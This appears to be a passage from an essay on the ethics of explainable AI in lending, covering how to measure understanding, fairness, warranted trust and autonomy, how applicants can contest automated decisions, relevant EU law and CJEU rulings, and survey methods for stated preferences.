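- *Predicting*: anticipating what the system will do with a different applicant.
- *Intervening*: changing the input or the system to get a particular result.
- *Explaining*: describing what caused an output or how the system works.
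- *Designing*: specifying a whole system that meets given requirements.

The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but the order isn't strict. Someone may be able to explain how a scorecard produced a result but know too little about lending to judge whether the result was sensible.

Researchers have already tested most of these abilities. In one study that Speith and colleagues describe, participants worked out what a decision tree would conclude from a given input, which is a test of predicting. They also identified which values would have to change to alter the conclusion, which is a test of intervening. In another, participants chose between several equally accurate models that relied on different strategies. They had to assess the models' reasoning, because the accuracy scores gave them nothing to go on. (The second study evaluated LIME, another feature attribution method.)

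The ability that matters depends on the person and the purpose. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess whether a protected characteristic influenced the decision to reject her. An external auditor needs to assess the system's overall statistics and predict whether they will stay within the chosen standard. A developer who wants to fix a biased model needs to intervene. A study finding that explanations help people predict outputs therefore supports only those ethical claims that depend on prediction.

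The philosopher Maya Krishnan objects that such abilities result from interpretability but are not what interpretability is. She also thinks that researchers should aim directly at fairness or safety without first defining vague psychological terms. Speith and colleagues concede that abilities are fallible signs of understanding, since a person can repeat an explanation without understanding it or guess correctly. Researchers can guard against this by asking for the explanation in other words or testing predictions on many new cases. Speith and colleagues also argue that if researchers skipped understanding altogether, it would be unclear what explanations contribute. This is a good reason for researchers to measure understanding, but it matters less to a bank that can catch wrong income figures by having a second clerk check them.

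### Why a better explanation doesn't make a system fair

Lists of desiderata often put trust, accuracy and legal compliance side by side, as if an explanation could supply each of them separately. Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, try to bring order to these lists with a taxonomy that has three axes:

- The *target* is the thing that a desideratum constrains. It can be the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the people involved or the institution around them.
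- The *functional role* is what the desideratum is for, such as gaining knowledge, guiding action, preventing harm, shaping people's experience or justifying a practice morally and legally.
- The *mode of justification* is the kind of reason that supports it. Some desiderata rest on measurable technical properties, some are means to an end and some are ethical commitments. Others are "meta-normative", which means that they regulate the scope and legitimacy of other requirements.

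Zhang and colleagues classify fairness as a property of the AI system. Its main role is protective, because it prevents discriminatory harm. It also guides action, because developers can use a diagnosis of unfairness to decide what to revise. They call its justification meta-normative because formal definitions of fairness can conflict and someone has to decide which takes precedence.

Two definitions of fairness can conflict even when a model predicts perfectly. Suppose that 80 of 100 loan applicants in group A would repay, and 50 of 100 in group B. A bank using a perfect model would approve exactly these 130 people. It would treat creditworthy applicants in both groups alike, but approve 80% of group A and 50% of group B. To equalize the approval rates, the bank would have to refuse some people who would repay or approve some who would default. The bank cannot determine which standard to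 adopt by testing the model further.

People often treat fairness as a property of the explanation, so a definition needs to specify what is being judged. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 15 of every 100 creditworthy applicants from one district and 5 of every 100 from elsewhere. The bank rewrites its refusal letters, and applicants' average rating of its fairness rises from 3.1 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, but the error rates stay the same. The bank has learned how its letters affect applicants' ratings. To make lending fairer, it would have to change the model or the decision process and then count the wrongful refusals again. A good explanation might have helped it discover the difference in refusal rates.

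Explanations can also be unfair, separately from the decisions they explain. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. Both get the loan, so comparing outcomes reveals nothing wrong. But the explanations show that the model counted debt more heavily against one applicant and income more generously in favour of the other. Explanations can also be less accurate for one group than for another, so its members get worse advice even when the decisions are equally good. But Popoola and Sheppard argue that fair explanations don't make a model fair, and that after-the-fact explanation methods can't certify that it is.

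Zhang and colleagues also argue that some desiderata depend on others. They draw these dependencies as a graph, with arrows from each desideratum to those that depend on it. In their example of a mandatory legal audit, fairness and other properties of the system depend on accessible and understandable explanations, and legal compliance depends on those properties. The next step is to identify which parts of the graph researchers can already define and measure. Tests exist for *faithfulness*, the extent to which an explanation reflects how the system actually reached its output. Understandability still lacks a precise definition, so they would focus research on it before promising that explanations will lead to legal compliance.

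Zhang and colleagues draw an arrow from understandability to fairness because auditors need information about whether the system is fair. A model can treat people fairly without anyone understanding it, so in Langer and colleagues' terms, fairness depends on understandable explanations only epistemically. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs rest on their own judgment and that nobody has validated them on a large scale, so the graphs are best read as proposals about what to test first.

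### Fair outcomes, fair procedures and perceived fairness

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) separates *formal* fairness, which is defined by mathematical criteria, from *perceived* fairness, which is a person's attitude. Either can concern outcomes, the procedure behind them or the way an institution communicates a decision. The example of the two groups of borrowers was about the formal fairness of outcomes.

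Deck and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerald Leventhal's six components of fair procedure: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias and correctability. Research on explainable AI has often reduced these to whether a model uses a sensitive characteristic such as gender or religion. Researchers can easily check this by looking up the characteristic's SHAP value, but the result can be misleading. A model that is not given an applicant's religion may still use her district, which can reveal much the same information, and SHAP and LIME do not account for such correlations.

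Using a sensitive characteristic can make a model fairer. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardized tests that predict success at college. Some students can afford training and a second attempt, so the same score can mean different things in different groups, and a model that uses group membership may predict disadvantaged students' success more accurately. A SHAP value of zero for the characteristic is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for equal acceptance rates. It also doesn't show whether a decision can be corrected, which requires a way to appeal.

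Perceived fairness matters because people can't object to unfairness they don't notice. Deck and colleagues suggest that the goal should often be *appropriate* fairness perceptions, which are positive if and only if the system is fair. A researcher could test whether perceptions are appropriate by showing one group of participants a fair loan approval system and another group an unfair one, with the same kind of explanation, and comparing their fairness ratings. She should compare people who received the same decision, because those who get the loan tend to find the process fairer. She also has to decide beforehand which system counts as fair, because a researcher who requires equal approval rates and one who requires equal treatment of creditworthy applicants could score the same answers in opposite ways.

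Deck and colleagues' survey shows how rarely the literature draws these distinctions. They analysed 175 articles published from 2016 onwards and found seven recurring claims about what explanations do for fairness:

1. They help achieve fairness in some general sense.
2. They let people report on formal fairness.
3. They let people analyse the sources of formal unfairness.
4. They let people reduce formal unfairness.
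5. They inform people's judgments of fairness.
6. They improve people's perceptions of fairness.
7. They let people build their own notions of fairness into a system.

Deck and colleagues conclude that many claims about explainability and fairness are vague, lack a moral justification or overstate what the methods can do. Some authors call explainability a precondition of fairness, although anyone with the data can compare approval rates without an explanation. Others treat any reliance on a sensitive characteristic as unfair without saying why. Others expect SHAP or LIME to help people make outcomes fairer, although developers can manipulate such methods. In one study, an attack on a model's explanations made sensitive characteristics look less important while the outcomes became more unfair.

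Deck and colleagues ask authors to state which method they mean, which kind of fairness it serves, how it does so and who benefits. Their survey doesn't show that explanations are useless for fairness, but explanations can't answer some fairness questions even when claims are this specific. According to *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025), these include how the problem was framed and where the data came from. A SHAP chart can show why a model expects an applicant to default, but not whether the bank should have asked a different question, such as which loans would leave borrowers in hardship.

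### Why higher trust is not in itself a success

Trust is a person's attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with principles of AI ethics and found that authors often use the two terms interchangeably. Of these papers, 108 discussed trust in connection with transparency and explainability. Many of the 108 assumed that explanations build trust, but the empirical results did not make clear when they do.

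In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) define a person as trusting a system if she believes it can keep to a particular "contract" and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. The contract is whatever she expects of the system, so trust is always in something specific. A loan officer may trust a model to rank applicants by risk but not to treat every district equally. If a questionnaire asks only "Do you trust the system?", his answer mixes the two. Trust also requires that something is at stake, so Jacovi and colleagues hold that asking people whether they trust a model in a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

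Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. Suppose an officer trusts a model because its interface looks expensive. His trust is unwarranted even though the model is accurate, since he would trust a bad model with the same interface just as much. If trust exceeds trustworthiness, people misuse the system, and if it falls short, they fail to use a system that could help them.

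This definition leads to a test with three steps. A researcher measures people's trust, makes the system better or worse, and measures their trust again. The more their trust changes with the system, the more of it was warranted. To find out what an explanation contributes, she can compare groups with and without it, as in these invented results on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Explanation the officers receive | Trust in the good model | Trust in the worsened model | Difference |
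|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Friendly but uninformative | 75 | 72 | 3 |
| Accurate and relevant | 66 | 41 | 25 |

The officers trust both models most when given the friendly explanation, but they hardly distinguish between the two. The accurate explanation lowers average trust from 57.5 to 53.5, yet it is the only one that helps the officers see which model deserves their trust. Anyone who looked only at average trust would wrongly recommend the friendly explanation.

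An explanation can also warrant trust in a model whose overall accuracy is poor. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that does no better than chance overall but is more reliable for some kinds of cases. Suppose it is correct for 80 of 100 employees and 20 of 100 self-employed applicants. An officer who learns this from an explanation can rely on the model for employees and assess self-employed applicants himself.

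The test works only if the officers see enough cases to notice that the model has become worse, and a change too small for them to notice might still harm applicants. Trust also differs from *appropriate reliance*, which means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An officer may follow a model he distrusts because his manager expects him to, so a researcher has to measure his behaviour separately.

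### The parts of autonomy

The loan officer's autonomy is his ability to reach his own judgment, even when a system recommends one. The applicant's autonomy concerns her life as a whole. The philosopher Bram Vaassen argues that opaque algorithms in life-changing decisions can prevent people from shaping their lives according to their own goals and preferences. For both people, it helps to separate understanding of one's situation, control over the decision and freedom from manipulation, because a person can have one without the others.

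Speith and colleagues show how to test the understanding that Vredenburgh's idea of informed self-advocacy requires by translating it into abilities. To plan, a loan applicant needs to be able to predict whether the bank will approve her and, after a refusal, to change the circumstances that affect the decision. To hold the bank to account, she needs to be able to assess whether the refusal was appropriate, which may require an officer who can explain the reasons for the bank's rule. A researcher could give participants a refusal letter, ask which of four changes would lead to approval and check their answers by running the model.

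Control requires more than understanding. According to research on human oversight that Zhang and colleagues draw on, a person overseeing a system needs knowledge of the decision, causal influence over the outcome, self-control and suitable intentions. Explanations mainly provide the knowledge. A tired officer with 30 files left to review and a manager who reverses most overrides has little control when he spots an error, however clear the explanation is. A researcher could plant errors in the recommendations and count how many the officers override and how many of those overrides stand. The applicant doesn't make the decision, so her control lies mostly in choosing whether and how to apply, and in being able to contest the result.

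Manipulation is the hardest part to test. Duenser and Douglas warn that explanations meant to foster trust could nudge people towards a belief or action that someone else prefers. An experiment cited by Deck and colleagues showed that providers have an incentive to choose the explanation with the least "denunciatory power", or capacity to reveal an unfair incident, because it brings them less negative feedback. For example, a bank might refuse an applicant because of both her balance and her district, but mention only the balance in its letter. What the letter says would be true, and she would be free to appeal, but she would see no reason to.

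A researcher could send some participants the bank's selective letter and others the complete one, and compare how many appeal. A difference wouldn't prove manipulation, since the complete letter gives people a good reason to appeal, which is a legitimate way to influence them. It would be stronger evidence of manipulation if those who got the selective letter objected once they learned what the bank had left out. Even then, the researcher needs an ethical argument about which omissions are wrong, because every short letter leaves something out. Asking participants how much in control they felt would not reveal the problem, since successful manipulation can leave that feeling intact.

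| Value | Ethical definition | Usual measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trust that rests on the system's actual trustworthiness | Ratings of trust in the system | Whether trust would fall if the system got worse |
| Autonomy | Understanding one's situation, having real control over one's part in the decision and being free from manipulation | Ratings of how much in control people feel | Errors people don't notice, overrides that have no effect, and selective explanations |
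| Fair outcomes | A distribution of loans and errors across groups that meets a justified standard | Differences in approval or error rates | Which standard is justified when several conflict |
| Fair procedure | A consistent, accurate, ethical, representative, unbiased and correctable process | Whether the model uses a sensitive characteristic | Correlated characteristics, such as district, and whether anyone can correct a mistake |
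| Perceived fairness | Regarding a system as fair if and only if it is | Average ratings of fairness | Whether people rate fair systems higher than unfair ones |
| Understanding | Having the abilities that one's purpose requires | Ratings of one's own understanding | Overconfidence, and which abilities people actually have |

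## What law and explanations offer a person who contests a decision

Suppose the applicant's file lists a $9,000 debt that belongs to another woman with the same name. The bank refuses the loan and writes that it would have approved her with $6,000 less debt. If she takes this as advice, she will spend years paying down her own debts, even though she may be able to get the refusal reversed within weeks by asking which debts the bank counted.

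Paying down her debts is a form of *recourse*, which means getting a better decision later by changing one's circumstances. Asking about the debts is a step towards *contesting* the refusal, which means challenging it as mistaken and getting it corrected. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that someone who seeks recourse accepts the past decision as sound. Someone who contests it is the bank's opponent, because the bank may lose her trust or face a legal claim if it helps her find its mistake. Recourse and contesting also need different information. Advice about recourse has to concern things she can change, such as her savings, whereas evidence of discrimination usually concerns things she can't, such as her ethnicity. A single counterfactual explanation is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes.

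Huang and Grote also distinguish two standards of evidence. Information meets the *triggering standard* if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, and the *overturn standard* if it is enough to reverse the decision. They define contestability by the triggering standard. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what it takes to overturn a decision, using definitions precise enough to allow proofs.

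### Three senses of a correct decision

Freiesleben and colleagues start from what the decision-maker is trying to do. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. The *normatively correct* decision about an applicant *i* is therefore

d*(i) = 1 (approve) if she would repay, and 0 (refuse) if she would not

"Normatively" has a narrow meaning here. It refers to the bank's own aim, whether or not that aim is morally justified.

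The bank can't see the future, so it relies on characteristics such as income and debt. Let *x* be the applicant's true characteristics, *p(x)* the probability that someone with these characteristics repays, and τ (tau) the threshold above which the bank lends. The *epistemically correct* decision is

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Choosing τ means choosing how many good borrowers to turn away to avoid defaults. If 60 of 100 people with the same characteristics would repay and τ is 0.5, approving all 100 is epistemically correct, although 40 of the approvals are normatively incorrect.

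The bank doesn't know p(x) either, and its file may contain errors. It has only a model's estimate, p̂, and the recorded data, x̃. The *actual decision* is

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Comparing these decisions gives four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What has gone wrong | Does it justify reversing the decision? |
|---|---|---|
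| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would repay, or approved someone who would not | Yes, by the bank's own aim |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision differs from what the person's true characteristics warrant | Yes, by the bank's own threshold |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about at least one case close to hers | No |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for at least one case close to hers | No |

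Almost every model gets some cases wrong, so an applicant who shows that the bank's model errs in a case close to hers gives the bank little reason to change its decision about her.

### Why explanations reveal only a nearby error

An explanation can look like proof of a mistake when it conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers and found a refused applicant who had asked for 1,344. The tree would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, so something is clearly wrong with the tree. (They let it grow without limit, and it was right in 68% of cases, when approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. The example illustrates the conflict but doesn't show how often deployed models produce one.)

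It is still unclear whether the refusal was wrong. If two nearly identical applications deserve the same decision, one of the two decisions is mistaken, but it may be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general point with a small artificial example. Each person has a single characteristic between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repaying. The threshold for approval is 0.5, and the model wrongly doubles any probability below 0.5. Someone at 0.20 therefore gets an estimate of 0.40 and is correctly refused, while someone at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is wrongly approved. A counterfactual explanation would tell the first person that a tiny change would have brought approval. She would have found a real error, but correcting it would only take the loan away from the person at 0.26.

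*LIME*, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs around one case, reveals even less. In the same example, the model's estimate falls as the characteristic increases above 0.5, although it should rise, so someone at 0.60 gets 0.80 and someone at 0.65 gets 0.70. A LIME explanation would show that the characteristic counts in the wrong direction, yet the model correctly approves both people. The wrong direction proves only that some probabilities are wrong, and only if the linear formula fits the model closely enough.

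*Anchors* are rules that are enough to settle the model's decision for cases close to a given one. Suppose the bank's model refuses nearly everyone who has less than $5,000 saved and wants a loan for more than three years. The applicant believes that anyone who has repaid every earlier debt should get a loan. If she is right, the model is wrong about some people whom both rules cover. In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample, the common-sense rule doesn't cover the person in question, so the conflict doesn't prove that the model is wrong about her. If a correct rule did cover her, the refusal would already contradict it, and she wouldn't need the anchor. It is hard to show that such a rule has no exceptions. Heavy debts, for example, can outweigh even a very high salary.

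All of this assumes that common sense is right, which it often isn't. A bank can have good legal reasons to lend to an 18-year-old but not to a 17-year-old with an almost identical application.

### What the refused applicant can argue

Suppose the bank's threshold in the applicant's case is 0.5. On the recorded data, the bank's model estimates her probability of repaying at 0.44, so the bank refuses her. With the other woman's debt removed, the estimate is 0.61. A second model that the bank trained in the same way, and that performs equally well, gives 0.55 on the recorded data.

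The change from 0.44 to 0.61 is her best argument. If she can prove that the debt isn't hers, the bank's own model and threshold require an approval, and the refusal is epistemically contestable. This argument depends on the model deciding correctly on her true data. The bank could question that, but it would then be doubting the model it uses to refuse people. She needs to show both that the debt isn't hers and that removing it raises the estimate enough to meet the threshold. If the corrected estimate were 0.48, the bank would have to correct its file but could still refuse the loan. An estimate of 0.61 also doesn't show that she will repay, since 39 of 100 people like her would not.

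The estimate of 0.55 supports a different argument. The two models may differ only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random numbers used to start their training. One approves her and the other refuses her, so one of the two decisions must be wrong given the recorded data. Unless the bank has a good reason to prefer its own model, she can argue that the refusal was partly due to luck.

Freiesleben and colleagues use this disagreement to derive a lower bound on error. Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, of which 70 refuse her and 30 approve her. If she should be approved, 70 models are wrong, and if she should be refused, 30 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This is not the chance that her refusal is mistaken, because if refusal is correct, the bank's model is right and only the approving models are wrong. The disagreement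 is thus a strong reason to review her case but a weak reason to reverse the decision. Disagreement from a single extra model is a weaker reason still, because someone could keep training models until one disagreed. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the bank to draw the comparison models at random and without regard to her data.

She also can't just add the two arguments together, because the bound assumes correct data and the second model produced its 0.55 from data that included somebody else's debt. She should first get the file corrected and then ask what the second model estimates. If it gives 0.66, both models approve her, and if it gives 0.47, the models disagree again, but this time the model the bank uses approves her.

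If the file had been accurate, she could still have offered what Freiesleben and colleagues call *overruling evidence*, which is evidence about something the model doesn't use. Say she has a signed contract for a better-paid job. If 58 of 100 people with her characteristics and such a contract would repay, a bank that refuses her based on 0.44 is ignoring evidence it should care about. Such evidence is usually the closest anyone can get to showing that a decision is normatively incorrect. But the bank has no model that includes job contracts, so she has to persuade an officer that hers makes enough of a difference.

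To support this kind of evidence, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that ideal models make no more normatively incorrect decisions, on average, when they use more information. The proof works for a threshold of 0.5, but not for every threshold. Suppose a cautious bank sets its threshold at 0.9 and approves a group of whom 91% would repay, so 9% of its decisions are wrong. New evidence splits the group into two equal halves with repayment rates of 99% and 83%. The bank now refuses the second half, and 42% of its decisions are wrong, mostly because it turns away people who would have repaid. The bank still does better by its own standards, because a threshold of 0.9 treats a default as nine times as bad as a lost borrower. More evidence therefore serves the bank's aims, which may differ from the applicants'.

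### Whether the bank's own standards are enough

Freiesleben and colleagues hold decision-makers to their own norms because most disputes never reach a court, and in a negotiation the bank can hardly reject a standard it chose. But this also lets the bank decide how much people can contest. If it raised the threshold τ to 0.65, the applicant's corrected estimate of 0.61 would no longer help her. She could object that 0.65 is too strict, but that would be a moral argument about who should bear the consequences of errors.

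Discrimination is a more serious problem. Suppose a person's religion helps to predict repayment, perhaps because employers discriminate against its members. A model that uses religion might estimate a 0.46 probability of repayment for the applicant and 0.52 for an otherwise identical person of another faith. If both estimates are accurate, refusing her is epistemically correct, but she still has an obvious complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge such ethical grounds but set them aside, which an account of what the bank owes her can't do.

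Huang and Grote's account covers this case because it relies on standards from outside the bank. They argue that a person has grounds to contest a decision if changing only an inadmissible characteristic would reverse it, even if other changes would too. In their example, Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The employer may regard the extra year as the smallest change and report only that, but Kenji is still entitled to rely on the other counterfactual. It supports his own claim without proving that the employer discriminates against his group as a whole.

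A rejected job applicant first has to learn that he would have been accepted if a characteristic such as his religion had been different, and the employer has little reason to tell him. Checking each characteristic separately isn't enough, because a model might favour white men without favouring white people or men in general. With *k* yes-or-no characteristics there are 2^k − 1 combinations to check, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. Even checking every combination can miss a model that infers religion from an applicant's district, because changing the religion on the form doesn't change the address.

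Recognizing some errors requires knowledge that the person may not have. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation says that he would not have been rated high risk if he weren't vegan. This is reasonable for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation helps him only if he or someone advising him can connect his diet and his disorder to his iron levels.

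Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find errors in the file, as the example of the wrongly entered income showed. Huang and Grote think it would be much simpler for the bank to show people the data it holds and ask whether anything is wrong.

### Letting people test the system

Because of these problems, several authors propose letting the affected person choose the questions. Freiesleben and colleagues want her to see her data and try a limited number of alternative inputs. Huang and Grote propose a similar number of tries, with help from a case worker who knows the system and earlier cases. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the most detailed version and defends *evidentiary rights*, meaning rights to the evidence a person needs to challenge a decision.

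Stewart lists five ways in which a challenge can fail:

1. The person doesn't know why the decision went against her.
2. She gets an explanation but can't check it.
3. She has evidence but nowhere to present it.
4. She can appeal, but the reviewers follow no clear standards.
5. She wins, and nobody corrects the decision.

Explainable AI mostly addresses the first failure. If the bank cites "high debts", the applicant knows the reason but can't tell whether the bank counted the right debts.

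Under Stewart's proposal, a person would have 30 days after an adverse decision to request access to a test version of the system. She could submit up to 50 altered applications and see the resulting scores, but not the model's inner workings. The test system would have to use the same version of the model that made the decision. In Stewart's example, an AI hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. That gives her grounds for appeal, and the employer must then justify the difference. The higher score doesn't automatically reverse the decision, since a reviewer may find that the altered application differs in a way that matters for the job.

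The limit on queries is a compromise. Unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people, while too few would leave discrimination hidden. Fifty queries would be enough to test every combination of five yes-or-no characteristics (31 queries), but not six (63). Companies could also cheat by making the test version fairer than the real one, as carmakers have done in emissions tests. Stewart suggests countering this with unannounced audits and penalties.

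Testing would also help some people more than others. Huang and Grote warn that people who know how a model works can adjust their applications to it, and that privileged applicants are better placed to do so. A case worker would reduce this inequality but cost money. If the applicant doesn't know that the other woman's debt is in her file, no number of queries will reveal it, so a right to test the system has to come with a right to see the data.

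### What EU law grants

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides part of this. Article 15 gives people access to the personal data an organisation holds about them. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. If an organisation makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, she can demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

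The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to exclude the applicant, because a loan officer made the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this exclusion in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which concerned a German credit agency. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Article 22 therefore still applies if the officer nearly always follows an agency's score, but it may well not apply if he weighs the whole file himself.

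In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court added that telling her how far different data would have led to a different result could be enough.

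That last suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, which can't by itself show that a decision was wrong. But the applicant can combine it with her right of access, which lets her see the $9,000 debt, and her right to rectification, which lets her have it removed. If the bank also tells her how the result changes without the debt, she has everything she needs for her best argument. However, the Court didn't say which variations a company must report, so the bank might report a variation in her income instead. It also didn't say that she may test the model herself or learn what other models would have decided. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can be read as granting both, but that reading isn't settled law.

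Companies often reply that their scoring method is a trade secret. According to the Court, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision generally did.

Article 86 of the AI Act would help people whose cases fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It entitles an affected person to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, notes that this right applies even when a person makes the decision based on the system's output. The organisation using the system, here the bank, must provide the explanation, not the company that built the system.

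At the moment, though, she can't use Article 86. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and an amending regulation from July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing creditworthiness, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms. The amended *Article 113* doesn't postpone Article 86 itself. In its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), held while the amendment was still a proposal, the European Commission explained that Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect as long as no system counts as high-risk.

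Once the legal requirement takes effect, someone will have to judge whether a given explanation is good enough. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) propose asking whether the explanation settles the questions that a person in the recipient's role legitimately needs answered. They applied this test to a recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before use. A rejected candidate who asks why she was rejected is asking about the whole process, including the recruiters and the competition, and some of the answer may be known to the vendor or to nobody. Similarly, if a loan officer never recorded why he followed a model's recommendation, no explanation of the model can supply his reasons. The test is a minimum requirement because it deliberately leaves aside whether people would understand the answers.

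### How people have fared when they contest decisions

CK did use her right to an explanation, but her case shows how little a person can gain by doing so. Dun & Bradstreet, the credit agency, sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, but the profile that had led to the refusal apparently treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain itself, and in October 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the law. The agency supplied nothing further, yet the City of Vienna refused to enforce the judgment because it considered that the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again, and that court referred the case to the CJEU. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after she first won, and the case still had to go back to Vienna for a decision. In Stewart's terms, CK had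 a forum and won there, but got no remedy.

Stewart looked for patterns across 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions, brought between 2012 and 2025 in 19 countries. In the 120 cases that had ended, people who had obtained at least some evidence about how the system treated them succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), and those without it in 1 of 11 (9%). The quality of the organisation's explanation seemed to make no difference. Among people with evidence, success rates were between 92% and 94% whether the explanation was detailed, partial or missing. All four people who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

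The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law was able to examine which applicants the tutoring company iTutorGroup had rejected. It found that the company's software filtered out older applicants, and it obtained a $365,000 settlement. But Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, couldn't check how a program called COMPAS had calculated his risk of reoffending, and the state's supreme court upheld its use in his sentencing.

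The difference between 93% and 9% can't be read as the effect of evidence. Lawyers tend to take cases they expect to win, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges this and calls the findings diagnostic, not causal. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted people as having partial evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so stronger cases were more likely to count as cases with evidence. One person did all the coding, and only 11 of the finished cases lacked evidence. In six cases against online platforms, people had full access to evidence and still lost, which Stewart attributes to a US law that shields platforms from liability.

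Neither CK's case nor Stewart's collection shows how often people contest decisions, because both concern only people who did. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 40 appeal and 30 of them win. The success rate is 75%, but it doesn't cover the other 960. Some of them may have accepted a correct refusal, while others may have had a stranger's debt in their file and never found out. To tell these groups apart, researchers would need to know how many people opened their explanation and how many appealed, and to recheck a random sample of the uncontested refusals.

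## What people say they want in surveys and choice experiments

Since an applicant's behaviour doesn't show why she left an explanation unopened, many researchers measure stated preferences by asking people what they want. In a *rating survey*, people rate how important a feature is to them. In a *discrete choice experiment*, also called a choice-based conjoint survey, they choose between hypothetical systems that differ in several features, and the researchers infer from their choices how much each feature matters to them.

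### Rating one feature at a time

Holm and Ploug (2023), in *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts*, asked 643 Danish adults about decisions in which an AI system might play a part, including a medical diagnosis, a consumer loan and a parking ticket. For each decision, respondents rated their agreement that each of five features was important to them, from 1 ("completely agree") to 5 ("completely disagree"). For the loan, the average was 1.69 for having a human who can explain the system's decision and 1.73 for a system that performs at least as well as a human decision-maker. Even for the parking ticket, no feature averaged above 1.90.

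Danes evidently want explanations of loan decisions, but these ratings would hardly help a bank choose between a more explainable model and a more accurate one. Respondents could agree with all five statements about importance without giving anything up, and most did. Holm and Ploug acknowledge that their design can't reveal trade-offs. People may also give the answer they think a sensible person would give. Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite this in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* as a reason to observe choices instead. They showed 340 US patients 16 pairs of labels for an app that detects an irregular heartbeat, and asked which app they would trust more and which they would rather use.

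### How a choice experiment puts a value on an explanation

Suppose researchers show loan applicants pairs of lending systems. In one pair, system A is right about 87 of 100 applicants and gives reasons, while system B is right about 90 and gives none. Each applicant makes a dozen such choices. The researchers vary the features independently, so that the accurate systems come with an explanation about as often as the inaccurate ones. They then assume that a system's value to applicants is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight:

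V = 0.08 × accuracy (in percentage points) + 0.4 × explanation (1 if the system gives one, 0 if not)

These weights are invented. In a real study, researchers look for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Dividing the weight for an explanation by the weight for one point of accuracy gives 0.4 / 0.08 = 5, so an explanation is worth as much to these applicants as 5 points of accuracy, or 5 more correct decisions in every 100.

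People don't always pick the system with the higher value. They care about things that the researchers left out, and sometimes they misread a question. The usual model, called a *logit* model, therefore turns the difference in value into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

If the explained system is 3 points less accurate, its advantage is 0.4 − 3 × 0.08 = 0.16, and about 54% of applicants choose it. If it is 10 points less accurate, its advantage is 0.4 − 10 × 0.08 = −0.4, and only about 40% do. The applicants' preferences are the same in both cases, but one newspaper could report that most applicants prefer explanations and another that most prefer accuracy. A percentage from such a study therefore means little without the size of the accuracy loss.

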